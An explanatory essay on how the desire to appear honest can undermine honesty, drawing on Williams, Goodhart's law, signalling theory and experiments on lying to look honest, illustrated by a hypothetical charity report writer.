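# How the drive to appear honest can undermine honesty

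## What is the difference between being honest and appearing honest?

Honest people tell the truth as they see it and take care not to mislead. Most people who value honesty also want others to know that they are honest. Telling the truth usually achieves both aims, since people ordinarily earn a reputation for honesty by doing so for a long time. But some people, such as con artists, appear honest without being honest. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have also studied a less obvious case, in which a person cares about honesty but her wish to look honest makes her less honest.

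Suppose Margaret works for a charity, where her colleagues know her for her candour. She writes in a report on a job-training programme that 70 per cent of trainees found work within a year. Some months later, a colleague tells her that the report misled readers. The figure covers only trainees who finished the course, but several donors thought it covered everyone who enrolled.

Margaret can check the report by going back to the enrolment records, asking herself why she worded the sentence as she did, and correcting it if the colleague is right. Or she can defend her record by pointing out that the number is correct, that a footnote gives the definition, and that she is the one who always brings the board its bad news. That defence may be entirely true, but it mainly concerns what people think of Margaret, and only checking the report can settle whether she misled them.

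### Sincerity and accuracy

Splitting honesty in two helps show what Margaret may have got wrong. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) divided it into two virtues, sincerity and accuracy. Sincerity is saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. Accuracy is taking the care needed for one's beliefs, and so one's statements, to be true. Williams thought of both as virtues, and not just abilities, because they require people to resist motives to conceal what they think, motives to believe what is pleasant, and laziness about checking.

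A person can be accurate or sincere without being both. Colin McGinn, who reviewed the book for *The New York Review of Books* in 2003, gives the example of a cigarette company executive. The executive may know the evidence that his product is harmful but be unwilling to say so, which makes him accurate but insincere. Or wishful thinking may have led him to overlook the best evidence, so that he means it when he calls cigarettes harmless. A smoker who trusts him is equally badly off in both cases.

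Accuracy in this sense is a matter of care, and a careful person can still be wrong. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* imagines a villager who shouts that a bear is coming when it is really an enemy in a bear suit. The warning is false, but the villager meant it and had every reason to believe it. McGinn argues more generally that nobody can reasonably criticize a person for a false statement if she did her best to respect the evidence. So the fact that Margaret's report misled people does not show that she was dishonest, but it does give her a reason to find out how the sentence came about.

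Sincerity also has to mean more than not lying. Williams reached this conclusion about trustworthiness in speech, using the example of a woman who tells you that someone has been opening your mail, when she opened it herself. What she says is true and she believes it, but you would not want to trust her again, because you also relied on what her choice of words implied. Margaret's report contains no false sentences, but her 70 per cent may be a case of the same kind, a correct number that readers would naturally take to mean something false. *Deep Honesty* (2024), an essay from the rationalist forum LessWrong, uses "shallow honesty" for merely not saying things one knows to be false. Shallowly honest people often still choose their true statements for the effect they will have.

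### Reputation as a proxy

A reputation for honesty is what other people believe about how honest someone is. It is reasonable to want one. Amanda Askell notes in *Some noise on signaling* (2017) that a person known to be honest about her abilities, even when she has an incentive to lie, has less need to prove them in other ways because she can just say what she can do. Williams also counts shame at the thought of being seen as a liar among the motives that support sincerity, so concern for reputation does not always corrupt honesty.

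Nobody can observe honesty directly. Colleagues see that Margaret admits small faults, that she brings bad news, and that nobody has caught her in a lie. Each of these is a proxy, something people measure or pursue in place of what matters because it is easier to observe. Holly Elmore, in *Virtue signaling is sometimes the best or the only metric we have*, defends judging people in this way. Her example is veganism, which is hard to fake because it takes forethought and regular social sacrifice. She thinks good signals like this are still among the few insights anyone has into other people's characters, or into their own. That seems right, so advice to ignore signs altogether would not help Margaret's board.

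Signs of honesty tend to become less reliable when the person being observed starts working to produce them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is the generalization that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, in which an observed statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A common illustration, repeated in LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, is a Soviet factory whose superiors graded it on the number of shoes it made, so it produced large numbers of tiny ones.

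When Margaret brought the board bad news because it needed to know, her habit was good evidence of her honesty. If she starts doing it to maintain her reputation for candour, she has a reason to choose news that makes her look brave, and she may leave out an embarrassing mistake in her own figures.

The published work closest to this idea is a LessWrong essay by Valentine, *Signaling isn't about signaling, it's about Goodhart* (2022). In its example, a man selling a used car knows the car is good and wants the buyer, Bob, to trust him. He shows Bob the mechanic's papers, lets him look under the hood and tries to be likeable. Bob knows a crooked salesman would do the same, so the seller looks for signs that are harder to fake, and Bob gets warier. Valentine advises the seller to answer Bob's questions, stop trying to convince him, and accept that he may walk away. Valentine claims this is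 almost always more effective, though he labels the whole essay a fuzzy conjecture.

One commenter replied that honesty cannot give a seller the advantage in looking good, because an honest seller has to be good as well as look good, while a dishonest one only has to look good. This objection to Valentine's claim about effectiveness is hard to answer. But it does not address Valentine's other claim, that attention to the signs weakens their connection to what they are supposed to indicate. The argument about honesty depends only on that second claim.

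Image management is acting to change what others believe about oneself without changing the facts they would judge by. When Margaret means to serve honesty but spends the afternoon composing a defence of her record, effort meant for a goal goes into improving its proxy. That diversion of effort can be called "Goodhart leakage", though the term is not established. Valentine uses the term "Goodhart drift". In *Goodhart's Imperius*, an essay based on a class he taught around 2017, Duncan Sabien writes that "proxies are leaky", meaning that a proxy never quite gets you the thing it stands for, whereas leakage here refers to the diversion of Margaret's effort.

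### Seeming good and deserving it

The contrast between being good and seeming good is much older than Goodhart. In Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Glaucon asks Socrates whether he really wants to persuade his listeners that justice is better than injustice, or only to seem to have persuaded them. Glaucon then compares a perfectly unjust man, who has the greatest reputation for justice and can talk his way out of trouble if one of his deeds comes to light, with a just man whom everyone takes to be unjust. He denies the just man a good reputation because it would bring honours and rewards, and then nobody could tell whether the man was just for the sake of justice or for the rewards.

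Glaucon's challenge is that the unjust man appears to have the better life, so that people gain more from seeming just than from being just. His thought experiment separates seeming from being, which is hard to do by ordinary observation because honest people mostly have good reputations, and their conduct fits either a wish to be honest or a wish to appear honest.

But Glaucon's villain knows he is unjust, and most people would not enjoy living like that. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759, last revised in 1790), held that people want praise and also want to deserve it, even if nobody ever praises them. He thought that only foolish people take much pleasure in praise they know they have not earned, such as the liar who impresses the company with invented adventures. Other people like praise partly because they take it as some proof of merit.

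In Smith's account, Margaret has a check on her conduct that Glaucon's villain lacks. If she knew she had slanted the report, her colleagues' admiration would give her little satisfaction. But this check works only on what she knows about herself. If she can come to believe that the report was straightforward, she can keep the reputation and feel she deserves it. Smith recognized this danger and blamed self-deceit for half the disorders of human life.

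### From looking honest to avoiding evidence

Self-deception occurs when a motive leads someone to hold a false belief, usually by biasing how they handle evidence. This is close to the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), in which some motivation or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and her behaviour may suggest some awareness of the truth. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything else, including whether self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves. Margaret's case requires only that the bias has a motive.

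Williams thought that self-deception was at least as much a failure of accuracy as of sincerity towards oneself. He argued that making the possible victims of deceivers more cautious matters at least as much as reforming the deceivers, and the same should hold when the deceiver and the victim are one person. On this view, Margaret should worry less about whether she is secretly a liar and more about how easily she accepts her own account of the report.

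A commitment to honesty can itself give someone a motive for self-deception, as the essay *Know thyself vs. know one another* explains. If a friend promised to repeat anything you told him to anyone who asked, you would tell him less. A person who resolves to report all her thoughts truthfully has a similar reason to keep things from herself. Suppose she is unsure what she thinks of her friend Errol's art but has committed to telling him. She will be tempted to interpret whatever she feels in front of the paintings as liking them. Then she and Errol both end up with a false belief, whereas if she had been prepared to lie to him, she would at least have been free to find out her own opinion.

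The argument depends on two empirical assumptions stated in the essay. The first is that people cannot fully control how deluded they are about the contents of their own minds. The second is that the unconscious processes that do control it respond to incentives. If either is false, a vow of honesty does not have this drawback.

The same incentive applies to faking the signs of honesty. Someone who fakes them deliberately may get caught, and if she values honesty, she will dislike knowing what she is doing. A slant that she doesn't notice avoids both problems. In a comment under his essay, Valentine writes that a man who feigns appreciation for others might want to convince himself that he is sincere, so that the act is harder to detect. This can happen without any planning if Margaret gives up the distortions she notices in herself and keeps the rest.

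She then has something to lose from looking closely. Sabien describes a man who wants to lose weight and decides to weigh himself every day. High numbers upset him, and after a while even glancing towards the bathroom scale is slightly painful, so he glances less and eventually stops noticing it. Sabien rates his own account as somewhat tentative, and the man has no audience, so the example illustrates avoidance without any concern for reputation. Margaret could come to avoid her enrolment records in the same way, and she also has her colleagues' good opinion to lose. Willful ignorance is choosing not to obtain available information because of what it might show, and Margaret would be doing this if she left the records closed for that reason.

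The whole argument has five links, and each can be tested.

| Link | In Margaret's case | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wants others to believe that she is honest. | She values her name for candour. | Do honest people mislead to avoid looking dishonest? |
| Others judge her by signs. | The board remembers who brought the bad news. | Why does a reputation for honesty stop tracking honesty when people chase it? |
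| She can improve the signs without becoming more honest. | She can defend her record and leave the report as it is. | Why does a reputation for honesty stop tracking honesty when people chase it? |
| Conscious faking is risky and feels dishonest, so the pressure favours faking that she does not notice. | She comes to believe that her wording was clear. | Why does self-deception slip past the checks that catch lies? |
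| Evidence that would expose the faking becomes a threat. | She does not open the enrolment records. | Why would someone who values honesty refuse to look at evidence about themselves? |

Even if every step in this argument is right, two questions remain. The first is whether Margaret should be called dishonest at all when, by the end, she believes everything she says. The second is how often the process gets that far. Margaret's colleague did tell her about the donors, and a person who cares what her colleagues think may open the records for that reason.

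## Why does a reputation for honesty stop tracking honesty when people chase it?

Goodhart's law predicts that Margaret's record will become a worse guide to her honesty once she starts trying to improve it, but doesn't explain how. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They had regulation and machine learning in mind, but all four can affect a reputation for honesty, and only the adversarial one requires bad intentions.

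### Choosing people by their reputation

Suppose the charity wants a trustworthy person to write its annual letter to donors. The director asks the staff to rate one another's honesty and picks whoever gets the highest marks. The winner is probably honest, but she is probably also better than most at looking honest. Because that raises her marks too, the director should expect her to be somewhat less honest than they suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart and consider it the most fundamental of the four, since it happens whenever someone selects on an inexact measure, and no measure of honesty is exact.

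A small model shows how large the effect can be. Call a person's honesty H, and call the amount that image management adds to or takes from her score G. The honesty that other people perceive is then M = H + G. Both H and G follow a bell curve with an average of zero, so a score of zero means average honesty and not a liar. Honesty has a variance of 1, and for the moment G has nothing to do with H. Scores then have a variance of 1 + var G, of which honesty contributes 1. The best estimate of someone's honesty is her score multiplied by honesty's share of the variance:

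E[H | M] = M / (1 + var G)

If people differ little in image management (var G = 0.25), someone who scores 2 has an expected honesty of 2/1.25 = 1.6. If they differ a lot (var G = 4), someone with the same score has an expected honesty of 2/5 = 0.4, which is not far above average.

That comparison somewhat overstates the damage, because a score of 2 is no longer exceptional when var G is 4. About one person in five scores 2 or higher, compared with about one in 27 when var G is 0.25. It is fairer to compare people whose reputations stand out equally, such as those scoring two standard deviations above the average. Their expected honesty falls by half when var G rises from 0.25 to 4.

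| Variance of image management | Expected honesty at a score of 2 | Expected honesty two standard deviations above the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.89 |

In every row, people with better reputations are still more honest on average, but this assumes that H and G are unrelated. If less honest people do more to manage their image, reputation can stop predicting honesty. With var G at 4 and a correlation of −0.5, people who score 2 and −2 have the same expected honesty. The correlation could also be positive, since people who value honesty usually want others to notice it. At +0.5, the expected honesty of someone who scores 2 is about 0.57 instead of 0.4. The model doesn't determine which correlation is closer to the truth.

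In this model, the director ends up with a letter-writer who is less honest than he hoped, but nobody becomes less honest. Chasing a reputation for honesty does more damage than that only if people change their behavior.

### When people work on the signs

A rule learned from ordinary cases can break down in unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, and give the example of wind gauges that read too low when the wind is stronger than they can handle. The charity's board may have noticed over the years that staff who admit a couple of mistakes a year tend to be more honest than staff who admit none. But nobody on the board has met someone who admits a mistake every week. By the old rule, such a person would be the most honest employee the charity has ever had, though she might be careless or have learned that confessing wins approval.

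Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a sign directly and expects the thing it stood for to follow. Margaret might notice that the colleagues she most admires often bring the board bad news, and resolve to bring some to every meeting. Her colleagues do it because they want the board to know the truth, but Margaret does it because of her resolution, so her bad news is mainly evidence of that resolution rather than of honesty. She means no harm, and the habit could even be good practice if looking for bad news before every meeting makes her better at finding it.

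A reputation for honesty can also become less informative in a more benign way, when someone acts on a cause that honesty and the reputation share. If the charity gives its staff an extra week to check each report, the reports will be more accurate, which benefits donors, and the staff will look more honest. But the board will learn less from differences in reputation than it used to, because they no longer reflect who made time to check.

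Adversarial Goodhart requires a second person with different aims. For example, a fundraiser who has been padding his expenses might know that the board trusts people who volunteer their failures, so he tells it about a late mailing, and the board does not ask for his receipts. Rewards can have a similar effect. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A charity that gave a yearly prize for admitting mistakes might encourage its staff to make a few small ones.

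Margaret's own case is harder to classify. Like the board, she wants the reports to be honest, so she is not its adversary. But she also wants to keep her good name, and when she spends an afternoon defending her record, she serves that wish to the board's detriment. She can move from the causal case to something close to the adversarial one without ever deciding to mislead anyone.

### Does attention to a sign spoil it?

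In the model above, people simply differ in how much they manage their image. Valentine's essay on signalling helps explain why they start. He claims that attention, by which he means something like incentives, weakens a signal. Once a person is rewarded for producing a signal, she has a reason to look for the easiest way to produce it, which may leave out whatever made the signal worth having. Valentine describes a dieter who always weighs himself before his first drink of the day, and who then starts drinking less water because he is rewarded with a lower number on the scale. This harms his health, which he was dieting to improve.

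The used-car seller makes a similar mistake even though his car is good. He knows that if Bob leaves the lot, he probably won't come back, so he wants Bob to buy the car today. That gives him a reason to get Bob to trust the mechanic's papers whether or not Bob has good grounds to. He tries to hide how keen he is, but Bob notices the pressure and resists it. Valentine concludes that even if the seller gets a true message across, he has encouraged Bob to be swayed by the kind of effort a manipulator makes.

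Some commenters on the essay doubted that anyone can or should stop attending to signals. One had started making more effort to tell people when he appreciated what they were doing, so that they would know he cared, and he thought this had been very good. He added that if he had only wanted to maximize the signal, he would probably have made up compliments. He therefore asked which efforts a person is supposed to drop.

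Valentine replied that he didn't know. In Mexico he often speaks Spanish to the person behind the counter, because they will understand him better. He is choosing his words for their effect on someone else, but this seems harmless to him. He writes that he can feel the difference between this and the seller's efforts but does not know what it is. He also says in the essay that he cannot define what it means to drop all effort to signal.

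This gap is serious because a person who cannot say what she is supposed to stop doing cannot check whether she has stopped. Another commenter thought much signalling comes from unconscious calculation or self-deception, in which case the feeling of having stopped proves little. A third compared Valentine's ideal to upper-class people who avoid anything that might look like showing off, because showing off would suggest they had something to prove. Their restraint then becomes a signal too, and Valentine accepted that people who try to follow his advice may end up doing the same. Ignoring signals can also cause problems. One commenter knew a woman who gave workshops and had a client complain that her car was too cheap for someone in her position.

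The model can help fill part of the gap. Other people's picture of someone reflects both plain misunderstanding and image management. Valentine's Spanish reduces misunderstanding, and would do so just as well if he had something embarrassing to say. Invented compliments add image management. So Margaret could ask herself whether she would take as much trouble to be clear if it made her look worse. A sentence in her report explaining that the 70 per cent figure excludes trainees who dropped out would pass this test, since it makes the programme look less successful, but a reminder of her record of candour would not. However, she may be wrong about what she would do, which would make the test unreliable.

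### Signs that are expensive to fake

In signalling theory, a branch of economics, the standard reply to worries like Valentine's is that a signal can stay informative under heavy pressure if it is harder to fake than to send honestly. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can use a degree to identify able applicants even if students learn nothing useful from it, provided that able students find it easier to get one. The signal still works however much students think about it. A commenter on Valentine's essay made much the same point about the car, saying that asking Bob what he needs in order to decide is a great signal because it shows that the seller intends to provide things that would be difficult to fake.

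Margaret could send a signal like this by giving the enrolment records to the colleague who complained and inviting her to recalculate the figure. Doing so would carry little risk for Margaret if her report was straightforward, but a good deal if it wasn't.

The reply works well when how hard a signal is to send depends mainly on whether the sender has the quality in question, and less well when it also depends on skill. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) models people who differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them, which is what observers want to know, and in "gaming ability", which is how easily they can do better than that for show. Observers see only the result. As the rewards for looking good increase, the result reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about what they would do unobserved. School tests are one of the applications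 the paper discusses. A high mark may come from a pupil who knows the subject or from one who is good at preparing for tests, and it becomes harder to tell which when more depends on the mark.

A simplified version connects this to the formula for reputation. Suppose a person can add g points to her apparent honesty with effort g²/(2k), where k is her skill, so a more skilful person needs less effort for the same improvement. Observers credit her with b points of honesty for each point they see, and each point of credit is worth s to her. Her net gain from image management is sbg − g²/(2k), which is greatest when g = sbk.

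If everyone is equally skilful at appearing honest, everyone adds the same amount to their apparent honesty. Observers can subtract that amount and work out exactly how honest each person is, so the effort is wasted but nobody is fooled. Signalling theory is right about this, and Valentine's claim is too strong, because people can attend closely to a signal without making it less informative.

If people differ in skill, however, they add different amounts, and observers can no longer tell a skilful person from an honest one. These differences are G in the earlier formula, and observers who understand the situation will set b at 1/(1 + var G). When the stakes rise, image management becomes more worthwhile, but observers also become more sceptical, which partly offsets the gain. Their scepticism slows the decline in b but doesn't prevent it. The stakes have to rise sixteenfold to take var G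 from 0.25 to 4, which reduces the expected honesty of someone who scores 2 from 1.6 to 0.4.

The model implies that reputations should be fairly accurate where little depends on them. In an office where nobody gets promoted for candour, few people will bother to fake it. The risk of an inaccurate reputation is greater for politicians, and for someone like Margaret whose standing rests on her reputation for frankness. Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's behaviour to additional observers can leave the existing observers with worse information. If the charity advertised Margaret's candour to its donors, she would have more to gain from appearing candid, and the board might learn less from how candid she seemed.

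### What audiences reward

Observers in these models want to know how honest people are and make the best possible use of what they see, but real audiences may do neither. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when someone truthfully describes her own standards, using six studies with 3,545 people in all, along with several pilots.

In the pilots, few people other than government officials said that lying is never okay. Of 130 people who answered the question in Chicago parks, 8 per cent said so, as did 10 per cent of 154 people in a university laboratory, where 6 per cent claimed that they never lie. But when the laboratory participants chose the statement they would make in public to gain people's trust, 29 per cent chose "never". Of 166 government officials, 52 per cent said in private that lying is never okay, but only 36 per cent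 said that they never lie.

In the first main study, 1,021 participants read an interview with a fictional candidate for local office who belonged to their own party. In some versions he said that lying is never okay for a politician, and in others that it is complicated and sometimes okay. Participants then learned that he had made a false claim about who financed his campaign. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to vote for him averaged 3.01 if he had condemned all lying and 2.36 if he had not. They considered the candidate who condemned lying more hypocritical, but also more likely to be honest in future. In a statistical analysis of the moral ratings, expected honesty counted for more than four times as much as perceived hypocrisy.

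A second study measured 564 participants' opinions before and after they learned of the lie. It also included a candidate who said nothing about honesty.

| What the candidate said about lying | Willingness to vote for him before the lie came out | Willingness to vote for him afterwards | Moral rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is never okay | 4.80 | 3.05 | 2.79 |
| It is sometimes okay | 2.41 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
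| Nothing | 4.72 | 3.24 | 2.94 |

The candidate who condemned lying lost the most support when the lie came out, so hypocrisy did hurt him. He still finished well ahead of the candidate who had openly admitted that he made exceptions. The admission explains that gap, since condemning lying gained a candidate almost nothing over keeping quiet.

These lies were selfish, and people who say that lying is sometimes okay are usually thinking of kinder ones. Huppert and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 600 participants and a lie that helped someone else. A player in an earlier game had misreported a coin flip, probably giving up 25 cents so that another player would get a dollar. Participants still rated the player as less moral if he had said that lying is sometimes okay than if he had said it never is, whether they learned of his statement before or after the lie.

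In a further study, 598 participants had money at stake. Each learned a stranger's view of lying and whether the stranger had told a generous lie of this kind or told the truth for selfish reasons. The stranger then sent the participant a message, and had a financial reason to make it false. Participants could rely on the message or pay to check it. They relied on it 46 per cent of the time if the stranger had said that lying is never okay, and 29 per cent if he had said that it is sometimes okay. Whether he had actually lied in the earlier game made no detectable difference. Even participants who believed that lying is sometimes okay thought less of people who said so.

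So a person who lies now and then, as most people do, can lose trust by saying so, which is a direct incentive to overstate one's honesty. The participants' distrust may still have been reasonable, because people who volunteer that lying is sometimes okay may lie more than others. The experiments could not test this, because the researchers deliberately gave both kinds of speaker the same conduct. Strangers who said that lying is rarely okay lost little trust. They were relied on almost as often as the absolutists, at 45 per cent, and "rarely" was the most common private view in the laboratory pilot. The pressure to exaggerate falls mainly on people whose truthful answer would be "sometimes", who made up 40 per cent of the pilot group.

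Audiences also differ in what they count as honesty. Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues, in *When liars are considered honest* (2024), distinguish "belief-speaking", which expresses what the speaker sincerely believes, from "fact-speaking", which aims to describe the world correctly. These resemble Williams's sincerity and accuracy, but are styles of speech that listeners may or may not take as signs of an honest person. Fact-checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims during Donald Trump's first presidency, yet in an NBC poll in April 2018, 75 per cent of Republicans considered him honest. Lewandowsky and colleagues use the distinction to explain this, suggesting that his supporters were responding to his apparent sincerity.

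Their main evidence about political speech comes from four million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2011 and 2022. A program scored each tweet by how close its meaning was to words typical of belief-speaking, such as "feel" and "guess", and to words typical of fact-speaking, such as "evidence" and "analyze". The researchers compared these scores with NewsGuard's quality ratings, on a 100-point scale, for the news sites that the tweets linked to. In both parties, tweets with more fact-speaking linked to better sources. Among Republicans, a 10 per cent increase in belief-speaking went with a 12.8-point drop in source quality. Among Democrats, belief-speaking had no such association.

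The difference between the parties suggests that people can speak in this style without relying on poor sources. The tweets also cannot show why voters think a politician is honest, and Lewandowsky and colleagues leave to future research whether a taste for belief-speaking explains why people accept falsehoods. Loyalty could explain some of the poll result instead. In an experiment they cite, people looked at photographs of Trump's and Obama's inaugurations and had to say which showed the larger crowd. Among highly educated Trump supporters, 26 per cent chose Trump's, although its crowd was smaller. Someone willing to give that answer might also call him honest out of loyalty.

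Still, when listeners judge honesty by sincerity, a speaker can satisfy them by believing what she says, however little she has checked it. Margaret's board might well be such an audience, if it would forgive a number given carelessly more readily than one given cynically.

### How well do friends and partners know?

Friends and partners have much more evidence about a person than voters do, so image management should fool them less, but findings are mixed. Le and Chopik report in *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society* that friends show little agreement about who is honest, citing a 2025 study by Yang, Low and Chopik that compared people's views of their own honesty with their friends' views. But in the survey reported in *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, pairs of people who knew each other well showed moderately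 high agreement about each other's moral character, even after the researchers allowed for people's tendency to assume that their friends are like themselves.

Some of this conflict may come from what the researchers measured. The survey of well-acquainted pairs measured Honesty–Humility, a trait that also covers modesty and lack of greed, and friends can probably observe those more easily than truthfulness. Results for cynicism fall in between. In a study of 173 pairs of friends, people judged their friends' cynicism somewhat accurately but consistently underestimated it (Michigan State University, 2026).

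But agreement is a poor test of whether a reputation is deserved. If Margaret has convinced herself and a friend that she is always candid, their ratings will match and both may be wrong. A better test would compare a person's reputation with what she did. Le, Chee and colleagues (2025) came close to this with 214 couples in *Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate*. Each partner privately wrote down something they wanted the other to change, then talked to the other about it on camera. The researchers chose topics that people were willing to discuss but found uncomfortable. Trained coders compared the private statement with the recorded conversation and rated how honest the speaker had been.

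Listeners' ratings of the speaker's honesty were only weakly related to the ratings of outside coders who had read the private statement, with a coefficient of 0.106. They were more closely related to the speaker's own rating, at 0.378. This fits the worry that people can convince themselves and their partners together, but there are more ordinary explanations. Average ratings were above 6 on a seven-point scale, so the listeners had few dishonest conversations to detect. Speakers and listeners also filled in the same 12-item questionnaire, while the coders answered a single question.

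Immediately after the conversation, listeners who thought their partner had been honest were more satisfied with the relationship. The coders' ratings of honesty did not significantly predict listeners' satisfaction. Three months later, listeners' earlier impressions of honesty no longer predicted their satisfaction, but the coders' ratings did. Each extra point of honesty in those ratings went with about 6 more points on a satisfaction questionnaire where the average score was 129. The coders' ratings predicted none of the other outcomes at three months, so this could be a chance finding. If it is real, seeming honest has an immediate benefit, while the benefits of being honest take longer to appear.

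## Do honest people mislead to avoid looking dishonest?

Suppose that a year after the complaint, Margaret reports on a smaller programme in which 58 of the 60 people who enrolled found work. The figure is right, because she has counted everyone this time. But 97 per cent looks too good to be true, especially from someone whose last figure misled donors. If she wrote "about 85 per cent" instead, nobody would question it, and the programme would still look successful. But she would be lying, and making her own work look worse than it was.

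Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso (2020), in *Lying to appear honest*, argued that people do lie to avoid looking dishonest. This motive usually discourages lying, but they expected it to encourage lying when the truth is so favourable to the speaker that others will doubt it. They ran four studies with imagined situations, three with a game played for money, and two on whether other people are suspicious of very good results.

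### Reporting less than the truth

In one scenario, 115 Israeli lawyers imagined that they had told a client a case would take 60 to 90 hours. They charged by the hour, and the client would see only the total. Half of the lawyers read that the work had taken 60 hours, and 17 per cent of them said they would bill for more. The other half read that it had taken 90 hours, and 18 per cent of them said they would bill for less, at their own expense. The average bills were 62.5 and 88 hours, respectively.

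Some of the lawyers who cut the hours they billed explained that a client billed for the very top of the estimate might think the lawyer had padded it. But a lawyer could also bill fewer hours to keep a client happy, and many people would call that a discount rather than a lie.

The mileage scenario is less open to this objection, because an employee has little reason to do her company a favour on an expenses form. In it, 201 American adults imagined driving for work at a company that paid for up to 400 miles a month, where most employees claimed between 280 and 320. Those who imagined driving 300 miles claimed 301 on average. Those who imagined driving 400 claimed 384 on average, and 12 per cent of them claimed less than 400. A version of the study with 544 people in Britain gave similar results.

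What people say they would do is weak evidence, so the game matters more. In one version, 149 Israeli students rolled dice and flipped coins on a computer in private, then reported their wins to a researcher for about 15 cents per win. The researchers had rigged the program so that half of the students won every time, while the others got random results. Of the constant winners, 24 per cent reported fewer wins than they had, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The constant winners who underreported lied and gave up money to avoid being wrongly suspected of lying.

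According to Inverse, which interviewed Choshen-Hillel, the percentages represent 18 and 3 students. With numbers this small, the true share of constant winners who would under-report could easily be anywhere from about 15 to 35 per cent. Each win was also worth very little, and it is easier to give up 15 cents than a month's bonus. Some students may have thought the program was broken and felt uneasy about taking the money. About three quarters of the constant winners reported their improbable luck truthfully.

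The last two studies found that people do tend to think someone who reports an extremely good result has exaggerated, so Margaret would be right to expect doubts about her 97 per cent. But unlike the students, who had no way to prove their luck, she could attach the enrolment records.

### Lies that stop short of the maximum

Participants in experiments on ordinary cheating show the same concern with what an audience will believe. The standard method comes from Fischbacher and Heusi (2008). A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives that amount of money, except that a six pays nothing. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but each number should come up about a sixth of the time, so the experimenter can estimate how much the group lied. For example, if far fewer than a sixth of participants report a six, many of those who rolled a six must have reported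 a different number.

About a fifth of participants lied to get the top payment, and about 39 per cent seemed to be honest. Another 20 per cent lied but claimed less than the top payment, for example by reporting a four. These partial lies are odd if people only weigh the money against a dislike of lying, since someone who is lying anyway could get more by reporting a five. People may choose a four because it looks more honest, or because they feel worse about bigger lies even when nobody will know.

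Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, tested these explanations against each other by comparing a version of the experiment in which the experimenter could check what number a participant had drawn with one in which nobody else could know it. A modest lie can protect someone's reputation only when nobody can check, because an experimenter who can look up the number will recognize a small lie as easily as a large one. More participants told partial lies when nobody could check. Partial lying also increased when the highest outcome was rarer, which would make a claim to have drawn it more suspicious. A private dislike of big lies may also exist, but it doesn't explain either increase.

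Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond reached a similar conclusion from much more evidence in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). They combined 90 experiments of this general kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They tested many possible explanations against this data and new experiments of their own. The only explanations that fit the results combined a preference for being honest with a preference for being seen as honest.

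In *Honest Lies*, participants predicted the result of a die roll, then rolled the die and reported the result themselves. They earned more if the prediction was accurate, so the most profitable plan was to make a confident prediction and then claim that it had come true. But 95 per cent of participants gave up some money to appear honest, usually by making a reasonable prediction, while only 44 per cent showed a preference for honesty itself. At least half must therefore have given up money to appear honest without having that preference. Once they had made themselves look honest, people cheated as much as they could.

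Partial liars, such as someone who rolls a one and reports a higher number, already intend to lie, and their concern for appearances makes their lies smaller. The same concern gives someone who has won every round a reason to lie. Both move their reports towards a number that others will believe. That number is a good proxy for the true one unless the truth is surprising.

### Has anyone else found people lying downwards?

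Lying at one's own expense is harder to find in other experiments. Gneezy and his colleagues saw no sign of it, and their model rules it out. *Doing Bad to Look Good* (Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of project managers and investors that found very little. Downward lying is hard to detect in a die-rolling game because upward lies can hide it and few people get a result good enough to be embarrassing. If some honest participants lie downwards, the standard method may miscount them, because Fischbacher and Heusi's estimate of honest participants depends on nobody falsely claiming a six.

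The closest test is Barron's *Lying to appear honest* (2019), an independent paper with the same title as Choshen-Hillel's. Barron had 100 people in Berlin each roll two dice, one paying €2 per point and the other 10 cents, with a six again worth nothing. The aim was to test whether people would under-report the 10-cent die to make a high report on the €2 die more believable. On the 10-cent die, 63 per cent of participants reported a number worth two points or less, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Half of all participants reported a high number on the €2 die and a low one on the 10-cent die, compared with an expected quarter. Only 26 per cent reported two high numbers, although that would have paid more.

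Barron concludes that people gave up small sums to look honest, but another kind of cheating could produce much the same pattern. Participants chose privately which die would be the expensive one, so someone who rolled a five and a one could report both numbers correctly and lie only about which die she had chosen. If everybody did this, half of the reports would combine a high number on the expensive die with a low one on the cheap die, and a quarter would have two high numbers. The actual results are very close to these proportions. The low reports on the cheap die might then be a side effect of greed and have little to do with looking honest.

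If Barron's interpretation is right, the participants also misjudged what looks honest. Twice as many people reported a high and a low number as reported two high ones, so an experimenter who knew this would have no reason to trust the first group more.

*Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* offers a different kind of support, from a die-rolling study of 3,137 people. Among those who scored in the top tenth for the personality trait Honesty–Humility, an estimated 28 per cent of people who rolled a six, the most profitable number, reported something else. The estimate is very imprecise, with a range of 4 to 48 per cent. In the bottom tenth, it was 5 per cent. But the high scorers also claimed too many threes and fours, the numbers that gave equal payments, so they may have wanted to be fair more than to look honest.

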